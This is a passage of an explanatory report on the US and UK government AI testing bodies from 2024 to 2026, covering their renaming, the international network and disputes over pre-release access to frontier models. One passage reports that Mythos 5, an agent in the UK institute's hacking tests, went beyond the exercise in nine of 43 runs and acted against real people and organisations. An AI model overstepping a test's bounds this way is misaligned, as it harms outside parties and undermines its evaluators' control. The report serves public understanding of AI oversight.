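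Ilott and Leung said that the institutes were also doing joint research to classify risks and work out best practices for managing them, but the published output from 2024 consists mainly of the test reports. The same review of the year mentions no staff exchanges with the United States, which the governments had promised only to explore. The UK institute announced an office in San Francisco in May, partly to work "hand in glove with the US", but this was a way to hire people there and keep in touch rather than to exchange staff.

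The testing relationship continued after 2024. Both bodies, which their governments renamed in 2025, examined Anthropic's safeguards before later releases, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

### From two institutes to ten members

The promise to seek partners elsewhere produced the most visible results. At the signing in April 2024, Raimondo predicted a "global network" of government-backed scientific bodies. In May, Donelan announced a partnership with Canada's institute that included routes for secondments, and Raimondo announced a global network at the Seoul summit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

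The network adopted several aims of the April memorandum, including common testing methods, shared research and information exchange. At the first meeting, its members announced the results of the Llama exercise and more than $11 million from governments and philanthropies for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

British officials had hoped in 2023 to run the international hub for testing, but the US institute became the network's first chair. At the network's launch meeting, the American government announced a taskforce to test AI models for national-security risks, according to NIST's fact sheet. The US institute would lead the taskforce, and its other members were all American agencies.

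## Which government tests American models first, 2025 to 2026

By the time the international network first met in November 2024, Sunak had lost a general election and Donald Trump had won the American presidency. Both institutes continued under the new governments, but with different names and priorities.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Developers no longer had to give the US government the results of their own safety tests. The US institute survived, but it now depended on the companies' consent, much as its British partner did.

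### Three new names

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to UK AISI, and kept the abbreviation AISI. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been on the institute's original testing list.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title.

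In autumn 2026 the US centre began to appear under a longer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Burke (2026) wrote in an Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that CAISSI had the 2025 name "until recently". The change probably came within two weeks of 29 September, when, according to the White House, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's long-standing web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. By 12 October the UK institute was using the new name in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) and listing the centre as a partner.

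The US centre still signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks also include assessing "adversary" systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so the task of guarding against foreign regulation did not yet put the two bodies in conflict.

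### The memorandum and the technology deal

Neither government appears to have renewed, replaced or cancelled the 2024 memorandum. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a much broader agreement in which they promised to advance the partnership between CAISI and the UK institute, work towards best practice in measurement and standards for AI models, and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. They also repeated their 2024 promise to explore staff exchanges. The deal did not specify which government would test a new model first.

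That December, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the deal because of trade disputes unrelated to model testing, including disputes over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

The two bodies kept working together despite the suspension. In July 2026, AISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, carried out jointly with the US centre. They found that it was behind the leading American closed models at hacking. The model was a convenient subject because neither side needed an American company's permission to discuss it with the other. Both countries also remained in the international network, which met in Seoul that month. The network had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither the network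 nor the two institutes that had helped to found it still had "safety" in their names.

### The two bodies in the summer of 2026

In April 2026 the UK institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on transatlantic relations, reported that the institute was the only non-American body with access to assess the model's safety. CEPA described the results as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute's own summary was more measured, reporting "significant improvement" in multi-step simulated cyberattacks.

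By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons. CEPA reported that all of them were fixed before the launch. Herbie Bradley, who had helped set up the institute and was founding a start-up in San Francisco, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust". He attributed this to Britain's place in Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

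The US centre was weaker. Burke reported that its budget was $10 million a year, the same as in 2024 and about one-eighth of the UK institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

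The White House was also taking more control of model testing. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre around April. If the report is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the American testing body when his office asked companies to withhold models from the British one.

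American policy on access also became stricter that summer, though unevenly. In June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give US security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that participation was voluntary and that the order gave the government no power to block a launch.

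Yet on 12 June Lutnick used a different power, an export-control directive telling Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid breaching it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. The restrictions were temporary, and the UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, but the companies had seen how quickly Washington could cut off access to a model.

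In July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could have the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. ChinaTechNews reposted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let the UK institute test the model before release, although similar American organisations had received access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and reports fears of a "protectionist" trend among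 American developers. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

Named sources confirm the basic fact. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

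It is less clear who made the decision. The first reports presented it as Anthropic's own, but the announcement suggests the US government already had a say in who received the model.

Another possible reason for caution was an incident in late July, when AI agents in the UK institute's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no resulting harm, but it published a report on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests.

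This happened less than a month before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but none of the officials quoted in the press connected the two. Because of the pause, the institute could not have run its most dangerous hacking tests on the new model for most of September, even if it had received the model. The institute explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was ready to resume most of its work only around the end of the month.

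### The request from the National Cyber Director's office

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited people familiar with the matter and a senior American official who spoke anonymously. The official said that Washington wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies" and had applied this policy to every new frontier model. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

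A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Unnamed officials on both sides acknowledged the request and neither government denied it, which is fairly strong evidence that it was real. But nobody in the US government confirmed it on the record. The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

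It is unclear which models the request affected. Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover these models and counted it as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company had confirmed this. Politico's evidence that Anthropic was complying concerned Mythos 5.1. The UK institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so it was not completely cut off from OpenAI's models, though it may have received that model before the request.

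### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the UK institute early access to their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeated the newspaper's report that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico had reported a request. He also listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

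There is less evidence for the reversal than for the request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). No public statement explained why Washington had changed course or whether it had attached conditions.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story, so the institute went without access to the model for considerably longer.

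The working relationship recovered, at least in public. On 23 October Anthropic and the UK institute published companion investigations of what Mythos 5 had done in July. The institute already had that model, so the investigations do not show that it was receiving new models before release. The US centre moved closer to the White House in the same weeks. The Information reported on 12 October that three of the centre's senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, and two former officials told Burke in November that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

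### Who should look first

The American argument is strongest for models that are good at hacking. Such a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and defenders need time to fix those flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them. Every additional group with access adds some risk of a leak or an accident, and the July incident showed that a competent government tester can have an accident.

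But British hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones. If the United States spends a month repairing its systems before Britain sees the model, Britain starts its repairs a month late. The risk of a leak through the UK institute may also be small, because if the institute still tests through an interface, it holds no copy of a model for a spy to steal. Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. The argument also doesn't work for a model already on general sale.

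Britain's case for early access rests partly on the weaknesses its institute found in GPT-5, which were useful because OpenAI still had time to fix them. The institute is also better funded than the US centre and still publishes its findings. Critics of the centre's new reporting line told Burke that the White House might alter or mute the centre's results to please the technology industry. Tests by a second government would make it harder to do that unnoticed.

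These aims are mostly compatible. In 2024 the two institutes tested the same models in the same weeks before release, and neither had to wait for the other. Britain loses little if the Americans start a few days earlier, but if American testing takes up the whole period before launch, the British tests come too late to change the model. The June order's review window was 30 days, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to wait another month for British tests. A short American head start seems defensible for the most capable hacking models, but it is much harder to justify for every new frontier model.

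### The limits of voluntary access

Since 2023 the UK institute had worked to keep the companies willing to share their models. The dispute showed that their willingness was not enough, because the US government could ask them to stop. Sina Finance (2026), summarising the original report, said the companies had to either refuse a well-resourced tester that had been given priority access or risk angering the White House. After the June export directive, they could not easily treat a request from Washington as optional. For a few weeks Washington came close to having the exclusive access that TIME had thought possible.

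British ministers had already been considering a legal duty. In August, after the testing incident, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listing the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in British AI safety and concluding that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release.

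A law could stop a company that sells its models in Britain from refusing the institute for commercial reasons. It would help less if what happened in September happened again. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond what the committee called "the UK's jurisdictional reach". If Washington used its export powers to forbid sharing, an American company could not obey both governments, and it would probably delay its British launch rather than defy Washington.
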